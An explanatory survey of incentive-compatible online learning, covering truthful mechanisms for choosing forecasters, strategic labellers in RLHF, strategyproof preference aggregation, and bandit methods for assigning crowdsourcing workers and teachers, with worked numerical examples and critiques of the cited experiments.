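A source may have a reason to misreport even when every score is accurate, because it may care more about getting the next question than about its score. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) describes an agency that pays one forecaster a fixed sum, say $1,000, to research an event and predict it. The others get nothing, so each forecaster wants the best possible chance of being chosen next time. Prestige can have the same effect. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% of forecasters perks such as paid conference travel.

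Assume that every outcome eventually becomes known and that nobody can falsify the scores. The answers are now probabilities. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 80% can report any number q between 0 and 1, and the outcome y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the loss is the distance between q and y, the forecaster's expected loss is

0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q,

which is smallest at q = 1. A forecaster who wants a low loss would therefore claim to be certain. The quadratic loss, (q − y)², doesn't have this problem. For a forecaster with belief b, its expected value is

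b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = (q − b)² + b(1 − b),

which is smallest at q = b. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, so the quadratic loss is proper and the distance is not.

A proper score is enough to keep forecasters honest if they care only about their scores. If they want to be chosen, the organisation needs a truthful mechanism, a selection rule that gives each source its best chance of being chosen when it reports honestly, whatever the others report. Truthfulness also makes a regret bound more meaningful. The bound compares the learner with the source that gave the best reports, and if all sources are honest, that source also had the best beliefs.

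### Why exponential weights can reward exaggeration

Suppose forecasters A and B have equal weights, and the learner uses Hedge with the quadratic loss and a learning rate of 5. A believes that the chance of rain is 80%, and B reports 50%. B's loss is 0.25 whatever the weather, so A's chance of selection for the next question is

1/(1 + exp(5(ℓ − 0.25))),

where ℓ is A's loss. The table compares an honest report with an exaggerated one. The expected values use A's own belief.

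| A's report | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected loss | Chance of selection if it rains | Chance if it stays dry | Expected chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 74.1% | 12.5% | 61.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 | 77.5% | 3.7% | 62.7% |

By A's own estimate, exaggerating raises both its expected loss and its overall chance of selection. The exaggerated report lowers A's loss by 0.0375 if it rains and raises it by 0.2625, seven times as much, if it stays dry. A thinks rain is only four times as likely as dry weather, so its expected loss rises. But A's chance of selection rises by 3.4 percentage points if it rains and falls by 8.8 if it stays dry. The fall is only about 2.6 times the rise, so A's overall chance improves. After a bad forecast, A's chance is already so low that a worse one can't reduce it much further.

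The learning rate in this example is unusually high. At a more typical rate of 0.1, the best report for A is about 0.80004, so A has almost no incentive to exaggerate.

A source can gain by misreporting even without the curve of the exponential function. Multiplicative weights, a close relative of Hedge, multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss, so the new weight is linear in the loss. But a source's chance of selection is its share of the total weight, and the total also depends on the outcome. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with at least three forecasters. Forecaster A believes that the chance of rain is 50%, and all the others report that rain is impossible. If it rains, the others lose weight, so the same weight gives A a larger share of the total than it would if it stayed dry. A therefore does best by reporting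 more than 50%.

In 2017, Roughgarden and Schrijvers assumed that each forecaster wants a large weight, regardless of the others' weights. Multiplicative weights with a proper loss is truthful for such forecasters. Freeman and colleagues object that reputation is mostly relative, since doubling everyone's weight wouldn't change anyone's influence.

### Using probabilities as stakes

Freeman and colleagues found a solution in wagering mechanisms, where people bet on the quality of their own forecasts. They used one in which a forecaster who stakes an amount w gets back

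w × (1 − own loss + average loss).

The stakes add up to 1 and the average weights each forecaster's loss by their stake, so the payments add up to the total stake and the organiser neither gains nor loses money. With a proper loss, the honest report has the lowest expected loss. A forecaster's payment falls linearly as their own loss rises, so the honest report also has the highest expected payment.

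Their algorithm, Weighted-Score Update or WSU, treats the probabilities of selection as money. Every source starts with probability 1/K and stakes a share η of its probability on each question, where η is at most 1/2. The new probability is

p_i(t + 1) = p_i(t) × (1 − η × (ℓ_i(t) − average loss)).

These probabilities always add up to 1, so the learner never has to divide by a total that depends on the outcome. In the example with A and B, with η = 1/2, an honest report gives A an expected chance of 51.1%, and a report of 0.95 gives 50.8%. Sources stake only part of their probability because a source could otherwise lose nearly all of it after one bad forecast and might then take a long time to recover.

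The regret bound follows from the fact that no probability can exceed 1. Let L_t be the best source's loss on question t minus the average loss. That source's final probability is

(1/K) × (1 − ηL_1) × (1 − ηL_2) × … × (1 − ηL_T) ≤ 1.

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x², which holds for x up to 1/2, gives

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT,

because the learner's regret is the sum of the L_t with the sign reversed. With the best η, the bound is 2√(T ln K). For ten sources and 10,000 questions, it is about 303, compared with 217 for Hedge. WSU can also report the weighted average of all forecasts instead of choosing one, with the same guarantee if the loss is convex, as the quadratic loss is.

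Keeping sources truthful may still mean higher regret under the quadratic loss. A version of Hedge that combines the forecasts can keep its regret to order ln K, however many questions there are, but Freeman and colleagues left open whether a truthful algorithm can do the same.

### When only the chosen source reports

WSU needs every source's loss. An organisation that asks only one source per question can use importance-weighted estimates instead, but these can be so large that the formula gives a negative probability. WSU-UX, the bandit version, prevents this by choosing a source uniformly at random on a share γ of the questions. Sources can't influence that share, and the estimated loss is still linear in the true loss, so a source still has the best chance of being chosen if it reports truthfully.

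Its regret is at most

2(4T)^(2/3) × (K ln K)^(1/3).

For ten sources, this bound is about 6,660 over 10,000 questions and about 143,000 over a million, or 0.14 per question. For the same numbers of questions, the bounds for the loss version of Exp3 are 679 and 6,786.

The higher rate comes from how a linear update responds to noise. Suppose the learner asks a source one question in 100. The source's probability rises by 0.5% on each of the other 99, and when it does answer, a large estimated loss cuts its probability by 49.5%. The percentage changes add up to zero, but the source ends up with only 83% of its original probability. Noise can hold back the best source if it starts badly and the learner rarely asks it. More uniform exploration reduces the noise but sends more questions to bad sources, and balancing these effects gives the T^(2/3) rate.

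Freeman and colleagues tested their algorithms on forecasts of American football games from a contest on the website FiveThirtyEight. Each season had 267 games. In 2018–19, 302 of the 15,702 participants forecast every game, and in 2019–20, 375 of the 15,140 did. For each number of sources, the researchers drew ten random groups from the participants who had forecast every game and ran each algorithm 50 times on each group.

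WSU had almost the same regret as multiplicative weights, and Hedge did better than both. WSU-UX did only slightly worse than Exp3. No one could have predicted this from the theory, because WSU-UX's regret bound for ten forecasters and 267 games is about 594, more than the number of games. But all the algorithms received the same forecasts, which people had made for a public leaderboard, so the experiment could compare how well the algorithms learn from given reports but could not test whether people forecast more honestly under a truthful rule.

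### Whether truthfulness has to cost regret

WSU-UX did well in experiments, so its regret might have been of order √T, with only the proof too weak to show it. Mortazavi and colleagues ruled this out. For any choice of η and γ, and any large enough T, they construct a table of losses on which the regret of WSU-UX is at least of order T^(2/3). In these tables, the best source's estimated losses are very noisy for a constant fraction of the run, yet that source still ends with the lowest total loss. This result left open whether another truthful algorithm could do better.

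Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, showed that one can, and that a small change to WSU-UX is almost enough. Before dividing the observed loss by the probability p of asking the source, the learner multiplies it by

1 − η/p.

With η = 0.005, a loss of 1 from a source with p = 0.5 counts as 0.99, so the estimated loss is 1.98 instead of 2. If p = 0.01, the loss counts as 0.5, and the estimate is 50 instead of 100. The discount offsets the harm that noise does to rarely asked sources. It doesn't depend on the report, so the update is still linear in the loss and the rule is still truthful. The regret falls to order √(KT ln K), the same as for Exp3.

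Zimmert and Marinov also found an algorithm, LB-Prod, that needs no importance weighting. After a source with probability p answers and has loss ℓ, the learner subtracts ηpℓ from its probability. The learner then divides this amount among all the sources, including the one that answered, in proportion to the squares of their probabilities before the subtraction. Suppose three sources have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, η is 0.1, and the first source answers with a loss of 1. It gives up 0.05 and gets about 0.033 back, so the new probabilities are about 0.483, 0.312 and 0.205. The regret is of order √(KT ln T).

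Their third algorithm, TS-Prod, is a linear approximation of an algorithm similar to Tsallis-INF. Against an oblivious adversary, its regret is of order √(KT) plus a smaller term. If the sources are stable and one is strictly the best, its regret is logarithmic in T. So when sources care only about the next question, keeping them truthful doesn't make regret grow at a faster rate, even under bandit feedback.

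### Sources that plan ahead

Forecasters with careers to consider will care about more than the next question, and WSU is not exactly truthful for them. Freeman and colleagues show this with an example of two forecasters, A and B, who answer two questions. A believes the probabilities are 0.7 on the first question and 0.6 on the second, while B reports 0.4 and 0. A expects to beat B on the second question, and can gain most there if each forecaster's chance of selection is near 1/2 by then. Reporting 0.699 instead of 0.7 on the first question makes large swings in those chances slightly smaller. Even with η = 1/2, this raises A's final chance of selection by little more than one in a million.

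If the organisation hears from every source, it may not need exact truthfulness. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, report a 2021 proof by Frongillo and co-authors that exponential weights with a suitable learning rate is approximately truthful, even for forecasters who plan ahead. No forecaster has reason to report a number further than order 1/√T from their belief, and regret stays at order √(T ln K). For T = 10,000 questions, 1/√T is one percentage point.

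Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, made the guarantee exact by using lotteries. Before each new question, the learner holds a fresh lottery for every past question. It draws one source at random, and that source gets a penalty point with probability

1/2 + ℓ/4,

where ℓ is its loss on that past question. The learner then chooses the source with the fewest points. A source's report on a question affects only its own chance of a point in that question's lottery, and this chance is linear in the loss. An honest report therefore gives the source its best chance of selection at every later time, and it doesn't matter which of those times the source cares about most.

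If the learner hears from every source, the regret is of order √(KT) × ln T. The factor √K appears because each lottery uses only one source's loss, even though the learner knows them all. Giving every source its own independent draw would remove that factor, but the mechanism would no longer be truthful.

Under bandit feedback, the learner asks a random source on a share ε of the questions, and only those answers enter the lotteries. On all other questions it asks the source with the fewest points. With ε = (K/T)^(1/3), the regret is of order

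T^(2/3) × K^(1/3) × ln T.

This was the first algorithm with sublinear regret under bandit feedback for sources that plan ahead. With ten sources and 10,000 questions, the algorithm sends about 1,000 questions to randomly chosen sources. The first two factors of the bound multiply to 1,000 and the logarithm is about 9.2, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a run of this length.

The incentive can also be weak. In the same example, a source clearly in the lead answers about 91% of the questions, but only about one in 91 of its answers enters the lotteries. Honesty is still its best choice if it can't tell which answers those are, but it has little to gain from careful research.

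The mechanism is truthful only if each source believes that the questions are independent and that how well the other sources do on one question is independent of how well they do on the rest. Suppose source A has one rival and thinks that if the rival's first forecast is bad, the later ones will be too. A can win only in that case, so A should make the first forecast that would be best if the rival's turned out badly. That forecast may differ from what A believes.

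Komiyama and colleagues think T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for truthful mechanisms of this kind, but they haven't proved it. They also point out that a slightly modified version of their first mechanism improves on this rate, with regret of order √(KT) × ln T, if the organisation can pay one additional, randomly drawn source for a report on each question.

An organisation may also want to choose several sources at once. To choose five of 100 forecasters by running WSU on every possible group, it would have to track about 75 million groups. Sadeghi and Fazel instead add random noise to each source's total loss and choose the sources with the lowest results. This method is approximately truthful with Laplace noise, which makes large values relatively common, but not with Gaussian noise. Under Gaussian noise, large values are so rare that a source far behind can multiply its small chance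 of selection by making a risky forecast that turns out well.

All of these definitions consider one source changing its report while the others' reports stay fixed, so they give no protection against collusion.

### Sources that keep part of the reward

A source may also hold back some of the value it produces. A contractor might produce work worth 1 point, deliver 0.6 and keep the rest. Regret compares the learner only with what the sources deliver, so if every contractor delivers nothing, the learner has no regret even though it earns nothing. Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg proved in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* that against low-regret algorithms such as Exp3, sources can settle into a pattern in which the learner's average reward goes to zero and no source gains much by deviating. If the value of each source's work follows a fixed distribution, the learner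 can use a mechanism designed to make the sources compete, and earn about as much per question as the second-best source produces.

### Labellers who help to train language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called labellers compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers labellers prefer. Labellers may want more influence over the result. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply weighted forecasts to this problem.

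In their model, every labeller sees every pair in each round and reports the probability that the first answer is the better one. The system takes the weighted average of these reports and trains the model on it. It later learns from customers' experience which answer was really better, and updates each labeller's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

This is multiplicative weights with the quadratic loss. The expected new weight is highest for an honest report, so Hao and Duan conclude that the mechanism is truthful. For N labellers, they prove that the regret is at most

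3√((T ln N)/2).

With ten labellers, the bound is about 322 over 10,000 rounds. But the paper describes weekly rounds as typical, which means only 52 a year. The bound for a year is about 23, or 0.45 per round, whereas a labeller who always reports 50% has a loss of only 0.25 per round. Bringing the bound down to 0.05 per round would take about 80 years.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The system must hear every labeller (full information), so the method doesn't help an organisation that can ask only one person per question. The system must also find out which answer was better in every pair, which is harder than checking a weather forecast because customers may disagree.

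The truthfulness result also assumes that labellers want a large weight regardless of the others' weights, although their influence on the average depends on their share of the total. Suppose two labellers have equal weights and α is 0.2. One believes 0.8 and the other reports 0.5. If the first wants to maximise its expected share, its best report is about 0.78. The benefit of misreporting is again very small, but the rule is not exactly truthful for this aim. WSU with averaged forecasts is truthful for labellers who care about their share in the next round, and its bound of 303 over 10,000 rounds is slightly lower.

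Hao and Duan also claim that simple averaging and taking the median both give regret proportional to T, and their proofs show that this can happen. If nine of ten labellers are always certain of the wrong answer and the tenth is always certain of the right one, the average has a squared error of 0.81 on every pair, while the best labeller has none. The median fails on the same pairs. But averaging can beat every individual labeller when their errors partly cancel. In a simulation by Freeman and colleagues with 50 forecasters and 2,500 questions, all the algorithms that averaged forecasts had negative regret, meaning they did better than the best single forecaster.

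Hao and Duan's simulation is weak evidence about real labellers because it uses randomly generated preferences. In it, the regret per round falls towards zero for their mechanism but stays positive for averaging and the median. Yet if the preferences and the correct answers were independent and uniformly random, averaging 100 labellers would have a squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 0.33 for a typical labeller, so averaging would have negative regret. The simulated labellers must therefore have differed in accuracy in a way that Hao and Duan don't describe.

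### When labellers care about the outcome

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who want the trained model to behave as they prefer and don't care about their weights. Each labeller compares a fixed set of answers once, before training. There is no correct answer to discover later, and the aim is to maximise the labellers' average satisfaction with the model. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences.

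Existing methods don't have this property. Suppose a model can behave in one of two ways, and two labellers judge it by two features. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. The first behaviour scores (1/2, 1/2) on these features and the second scores (3/4, 0). If both labellers are honest, a system that maximises average satisfaction chooses the first behaviour, because its total satisfaction is 1 and the second's is 3/4. But if labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as labeller 2 likes it, their views on that feature cancel out and the system chooses the second behaviour. Labeller 1's satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and labeller 2's falls from 1/2 to 0. In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

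Exact strategyproofness can also make results much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, however much data it has. Their proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular labeller or always choose between the same two options.

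Their method therefore leaves labellers a small incentive to misreport. It estimates how much weight each labeller gives to each feature, then takes the median for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it judges each possible behaviour by the least favourable estimates that fit the data. Suppose five labellers give brevity weights of −1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 3. The mean is 0.42 and the median is 0.2, so both favour short answers. If the first labeller reports −10 instead of −1, the mean falls to −1.38 and a system using it would favour long answers, but the median doesn't change.

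This needs the extra assumption that the system can adjust each feature roughly independently. The best behaviour then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative, and exaggeration can't change that. Some incentive to misreport remains because the system has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons.

Hao and Duan found that taking the median does not keep labellers truthful, but the two results don't conflict, because the labellers in the two models want different things. Suppose five labellers believe that an answer is better with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In the other model, the last labeller wants the system to use a number higher than 0.5, but gains nothing by reporting 1 instead of 0.9, because the median stays at 0.5. In Hao and Duan's model, each labeller wants the weight, all of which goes to the one whose report is the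 median, so the last labeller should report 0.5 too. All five may end up reporting the same number, which could be any number, because anyone who deviates has no chance of being the median.

For d features and n comparisons per labeller, the most that anyone can gain by misreporting in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method is of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that is larger if the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours poorly. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the possible gain. The method's shortfall from the best average satisfaction is of order

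√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

apart from logarithms and a similar factor for coverage. This holds if the labellers are honest, and also if each of them uses a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The first term is the error from using the median instead of the mean, and it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second comes from estimating their preferences and grows with the number of labellers, so if that number doubles, each labeller has to make four times as many comparisons to keep it constant.

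## Selecting human labellers and teachers: methods and results

On a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, an organisation pays many people a small sum for each label, usually with no answer key to check the labels against. *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama, 2018) presents BBTA, a method that uses exponential weights to decide which workers to ask. BBTA handles yes-or-no questions of several known types, since a worker who recognises sports teams may know little about cosmetics brands. It has a fixed budget of labels, can ask several workers the same question, and combines their labels in a weighted vote.

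BBTA begins with a trial phase. All workers answer the same few questions of each type, and their starting loss is the number of times they disagreed with the majority. After that, the learner buys one label at a time:

1. Choose the question whose current answer is least certain.
2. Draw a worker with probability proportional to that worker's weight for this type of question. The weight is exp(−η × estimated total loss), where η = √(ln K/(tK)) and t is the number of labels bought so far for this type.
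3. Add the worker's label and take the weighted vote. The worker's loss is 1 if the label disagrees with the vote and 0 otherwise.
4. Divide the loss by the probability of drawing that worker, and add the result to the worker's total for this type.

This is the loss version of Exp3 with a falling learning rate, run separately for each type of question.

Suppose three workers have weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 for sports questions. The first says yes, the second then says no, and the third hasn't answered. The vote is (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2 in favour of yes, where 2 is the total weight, and the certainty is also 0.2. Certainty is 0 for a question nobody has answered and reaches 1 only when every worker has given the same answer. The second worker disagreed with the vote and had a 0.3 probability of being drawn, so that worker's estimated loss is 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3.

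### What the regret bound covers

Let S now be the number of question types, n the number of trial questions of each type and T the total budget of labels. The expected regret against the best worker for each type is at most

2√((T − SKn)SK ln K) + (Sn²/4)√(ln K/K) + Sn.

The first term is the usual bound for S copies of Exp3 that share the labels left after the trial. The other two terms come from the starting losses. For 351 questions of three types, 30 workers, one trial question per type and a budget of 15 labels per question, the bound is about 2,520, or 0.49 per label. A worker who guesses by flipping a coin is wrong half the time, so this bound guarantees almost nothing. A larger budget can't help much, because even if all 30 workers label all 351 questions, giving 10,530 labels, the bound is still 0.34 per label.

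The regret also counts disagreements with the vote and not mistakes, so colluding workers can defeat the method as they can any agreement scoring.

Another weakness is that the analysis treats the losses as oblivious, although they depend on earlier votes. In the sports example, the second worker had a loss only because the first had already answered. If they had answered in the opposite order, neither would have had a loss, because the second worker's label would have been the only vote and the first worker would then have outvoted it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that losses may depend on earlier choices and leave this to future work. Exp3's pseudo-regret bound also holds against adaptive adversaries, so the problem is mainly how to interpret the "best worker", who is the one who would have agreed most with votes that the learner's own choices helped to shape.

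The learner asks about the questions it is least certain of, so it first gets one label for each unanswered question. With no other labels to compare these against, the learner can't learn anything about the workers from this first pass. The only early evidence comes from the trial phase, and it is modest. With 30 workers and one trial question, a worker who disagreed with the majority starts with 71% of the weight of one who agreed.

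### Three rival methods

Zhang and colleagues compared BBTA with three earlier methods. IEThresh, which Donmez and co-authors published in 2009, gives workers a point each time they agree with the majority. It computes an upper confidence limit for each worker's average score and selects every worker whose limit is at least a chosen fraction of the highest limit.

CrowdSense, by Ertekin and co-authors (2014), rates each worker by

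(agreements with the vote + 100)/(labels given + 200),

so someone who agreed on 80 of 100 labels gets 0.6. For each question it asks the two workers with the highest ratings and one random worker. It then adds more workers until the weighted vote is clear enough.

IEThresh and CrowdSense both use a threshold to decide how many people to ask, so the organisation doesn't know the total cost until the end. Neither distinguishes between types of question.

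Optimistic Knowledge Gradient, or OptKG (Chen and co-authors, 2013), uses a statistical model to choose which labels to collect within a fixed budget. It starts with the assumption that workers are right 80% of the time on average, and updates its estimates for questions and workers after each label. It then picks the question and worker for which the more favourable of the two possible labels would most improve the expected accuracy of the final answers.

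### How BBTA performed

The first tests used three standard datasets with 351, 569 and 768 items. Zhang and colleagues grouped the items into three, four and five types and simulated 30, 40 and 50 workers. They tried three kinds of worker on each dataset and averaged the results over 30 runs:

- "Spammer-hammer" workers were always right on one type and guessed on the others.
- "One-coin" workers were right 90% of the time on one type and 60% on the others.
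- "Malicious" workers were right 90% of the time on one type, 30% on another and 60% on the rest.

With one trial question per type, BBTA was more accurate than the other methods in all six cases with spammer-hammer or malicious workers. With one-coin workers, almost every method did well. IEThresh did worse than random assignment with a majority vote in all nine cases, because it kept choosing workers who had been good at earlier types of question. OptKG improved when a separate copy was run for each type, but still needed more labels than BBTA and CrowdSense to reach high accuracy.

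BBTA did worst without a trial phase, but a longer trial wasn't always better. Asking each of 50 workers ten trial questions of each of the five types uses 2,500 labels, more than a fifth of the largest budget for that dataset.

These simulations show that BBTA works well with specialists, but none of them tests the adversarial guarantee. Each worker's accuracy on each task type stayed fixed and the workers' errors were independent, so the results don't show how BBTA performs when workers change or coordinate. The malicious workers also weren't very dangerous. If the 30 workers' strengths and weaknesses are spread evenly over three task types, their average accuracy on each type is 60%, and their majority is right about 90% of the time.

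Two tests used labels from real people on Mechanical Turk. In one, 164 workers labelled 800 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first. Most workers were reliable and all the methods did very well, but BBTA reached its highest accuracy slightly sooner than the others. In the other test, 42 workers answered 204 questions, half about sports and half about make-up and cooking. BBTA did better than the other methods on these questions, with or without a trial phase.

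Most workers had answered only some of the questions, so Zhang and colleagues filled in the missing labels with GROUSE, a matrix-completion algorithm that predicts them from patterns in the existing labels. The filled-in labels may therefore agree with one another more than real labels would, making agreement look like a better guide to quality than it is.

### Workers who misreport on purpose

*Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (2021) comes closer to testing Exp3 on dishonest workers. It uses labels that 284 workers gave for 1,011 tasks about Amazon reviews. For each task, the learner chose two, three or four of the five workers who had labelled it, and earned a point for each correct label. The researchers randomly drew each simulated worker's probability of answering honestly and limited the total manipulation.

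The table gives the total rewards when the learner chose two workers per task, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Is the review about a book? | Is the review negative? |
|---|---|---|
| UCB adjusted for manipulation | 32,083 | 31,759 |
| Ordinary UCB | 31,673 | 31,109 |
| Exp3 | 31,570 | 30,879 |
| Thompson sampling | 19,853 | 17,241 |

Exp3 came within 3% of the best method, while Thompson sampling earned about 40% less. The researchers attribute Exp3's robustness to its adversarial design. Yet ordinary UCB, which has no such design, won three and lost three of its six comparisons with Exp3 across both questions. These workers lied at a constant rate and didn't react to the learner, so they were stable sources, only less accurate. The best method also had to know the limit on manipulation in advance.

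### Modelling the teachers instead

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, explicitly modelled each teacher. In their Hidden Utility Bandit, the options produce items at random, and each item has a value that the learner collects but never sees. At each step, the learner either picks an option or asks a teacher which of two randomly drawn items is better. Teachers may charge a fee.

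Each teacher has a rationality parameter β. If items i and j have values U_i and U_j, the teacher prefers i with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(U_i − U_j))).

A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very large β almost never makes a mistake. Teachers in between make more mistakes when the two options are close in value.

The main example is a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student. It doesn't know how relevant each kind of paper is or what mix of papers each conference offers.

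| Conference | Application papers (relevance 8) | Benchmark papers (relevance 5) | Theory papers (relevance 1) | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

The system can ask three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. They charge nothing, but each question takes up a day on which the student reads no paper.

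Choosing the better conference requires knowing how much better application papers are than benchmark papers. If application papers had a relevance of 6 instead of 8, ICML would be the better conference, by 5.2 to 5.0. The third professor would give the same answers in both cases, because with β = 50 they would pick the better paper practically every time. A less reliable teacher can be more informative, because how often they make mistakes depends on the size of the gap. With β = 0.5, a teacher would prefer the application paper 82% of the time if the gap is 3 points and 62% if it is 1 point, and about 20 answers would be enough to start telling these apart. Freedman and colleagues suggest the second professor for this purpose, but with β = 0.01 the two frequencies are 50.75% and 50.25%, so telling them apart would take about 40,000 answers.

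#### Planning what to ask

The Active Teacher Selection algorithm assigns a probability to each candidate combination of item values and paper mixes, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each paper or answer. Before each step it simulates many randomly sampled futures, including how the probabilities would change after each answer, and takes the action with the best simulated total. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change a later choice. The algorithm samples futures because problems of this kind, called partially observable Markov decision processes, are usually too hard to solve exactly.

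Freedman and colleagues ran Active Teacher Selection 25 times on each of 20 versions of the conference problem, for 1,000 steps per run. The baselines explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then committed to the conference that looked best. All of these methods recommended the best conference about twice as often as a random choice would have. Active Teacher Selection earned the highest discounted reward and estimated relevance most accurately. When it could choose only when to ask, and the professor was picked at random, it typically failed to find the best conference.

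The comparison with the baselines favours the new algorithm in two ways. The baselines learned only from the second professor, who is right at most 51.7% of the time on the papers in the table. Rewards also lose 1% of their weight with each step, so the first 200 steps carry 87% of the total weight, and a baseline that spends them exploring can gain little from what it learns. The comparison between chosen and random professors is better evidence that choosing teachers matters.

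In another example, the "teachers" are tests for COVID-19 in a vaccine trial: a symptom survey at $1.20 with β = 0.36, an antigen test at $42 with β = 1.32, and a laboratory test at $62 with β = 2.54. Active Teacher Selection found the best vaccine with few tests. Vaccinating at random without tests earned slightly more but did not identify which vaccine worked.

#### How much the model has to know

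The learner needs to know each teacher's rationality, β. Freedman and colleagues estimate it from how often a teacher gets one particular comparison wrong, so the organisation must know the right answer to that comparison. If P is that frequency, the estimate is ln(1/P − 1), up to a scale factor that is the same for all teachers. A teacher who errs 10% of the time gets 2.2 and one who errs 25% of the time gets 1.1, so the first is twice as rational by this measure. In simulations with β equal to 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is large compared with a true value of 0.01.

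Their upper bound on the number of questions is r(1 − p)/(pκ), where r is the number of correct answers required, p is the lowest accuracy and κ is the desired confidence. The bound is of little help because it falls as κ rises, although more confidence should require more questions.

The model also fixes each teacher's β for the whole run and assumes that all teachers share the same values. These assumptions let the learner draw strong conclusions from a few answers, but no guarantee holds if a teacher changes or deceives the learner. Suppose the third professor has preferred application papers to benchmark papers ten times and then slips once. With β = 50 and a gap of 3 points, such a slip has a probability of about 1 in 10^65 under the model. If the two kinds of paper were equally relevant, the eleven answers would have a probability of 1 in 2,048. A learner that considers equality possible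 will therefore switch to believing it and rank ICML above ICLR. The student would then lose a point of relevance per recommendation until other evidence corrected the error.

#### Simpler statistical choices

Other methods model only the quality of the labels. In *A Robust UCB Scheme for Active Learning in Regression from Strategic Crowds*, Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues (2016) study numerical labels, such as prices. They assume that each annotator's errors follow a normal distribution with a fixed variance, and look for the annotator with the smallest variance. Because squared errors are occasionally very large, they use a version of UCB that discards extreme values and still has logarithmic regret. They also add payments that make it worthwhile for annotators to do their best.

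*From Novice to Expert* (2026) assumes that a worker's quality rises with practice and then levels off. It fits a learning curve to each worker's results and picks workers by expected quality per unit of cost. Its regret is also logarithmic, but the tests used synthetic data, and the assumed curve doesn't fit workers who tire or lose interest.

### Estimating reliability as answers come in

An organisation that doesn't know how reliable its teachers are can estimate their reliability while learning from them. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) train a software agent using a crowd of people who judge whether its actions were right or wrong. Each trainer has a consistency C, the probability of giving the correct verdict. A verdict of "right" multiplies the odds that the action was right by C/(1 − C), and a verdict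 of "wrong" divides them by the same amount.

In the experiments, four simulated trainers had consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, so the multipliers are 9, 4, 1.5 and 0.43. If the first three approve of an action and the fourth objects, the odds rise by a factor of 9 × 4 × 1.5/0.43, or about 126. The fourth trainer's objection counts in the action's favour because the learner knows that this trainer is usually wrong. Without the fourth trainer, the factor would be only 54.

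The algorithm alternates between estimating which actions are best, given the trainers' consistencies, and estimating the consistencies, given the best actions. In a small version of the game Pac-Man, Erskine and colleagues varied one trainer's true consistency from 0.8 down to 0.2. An agent that always assumed 0.8 did badly when the true value was different, whereas an agent that estimated the consistency did well at every level. The agent that assumed 0.8 did best when that value was correct, so estimation slightly reduces performance when the organisation already knows how consistent its trainers are.

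The agent also chooses which actions to ask about, picking those it is least sure of. The table shows how much of the training time blood glucose stayed within the healthy range for three virtual patients in a type 1 diabetes simulator.

| Patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
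| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

The gain from choosing which questions to ask depended on the task. It was close to zero in a taxi game with many good routes. In a frozen-lake crossing game, on the map with the least choice of route, asking about uncertain actions instead of random ones raised a measure of learning speed from 19.1 to 26.4. All the trainers were simulated. Their verdicts were based on a policy trained beforehand, and each trainer's consistency stayed fixed.

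The agent in these experiments also gets rewards from the game or the patient model, which help it recognise a trainer who is usually wrong. Without such an outside check, a learner can't tell whether most labellers are reliable or usually wrong, because reversing all the correct labels and treating reliable labellers as usually wrong, and vice versa, would fit the data exactly as well. The learner then has to assume that people are mostly right.

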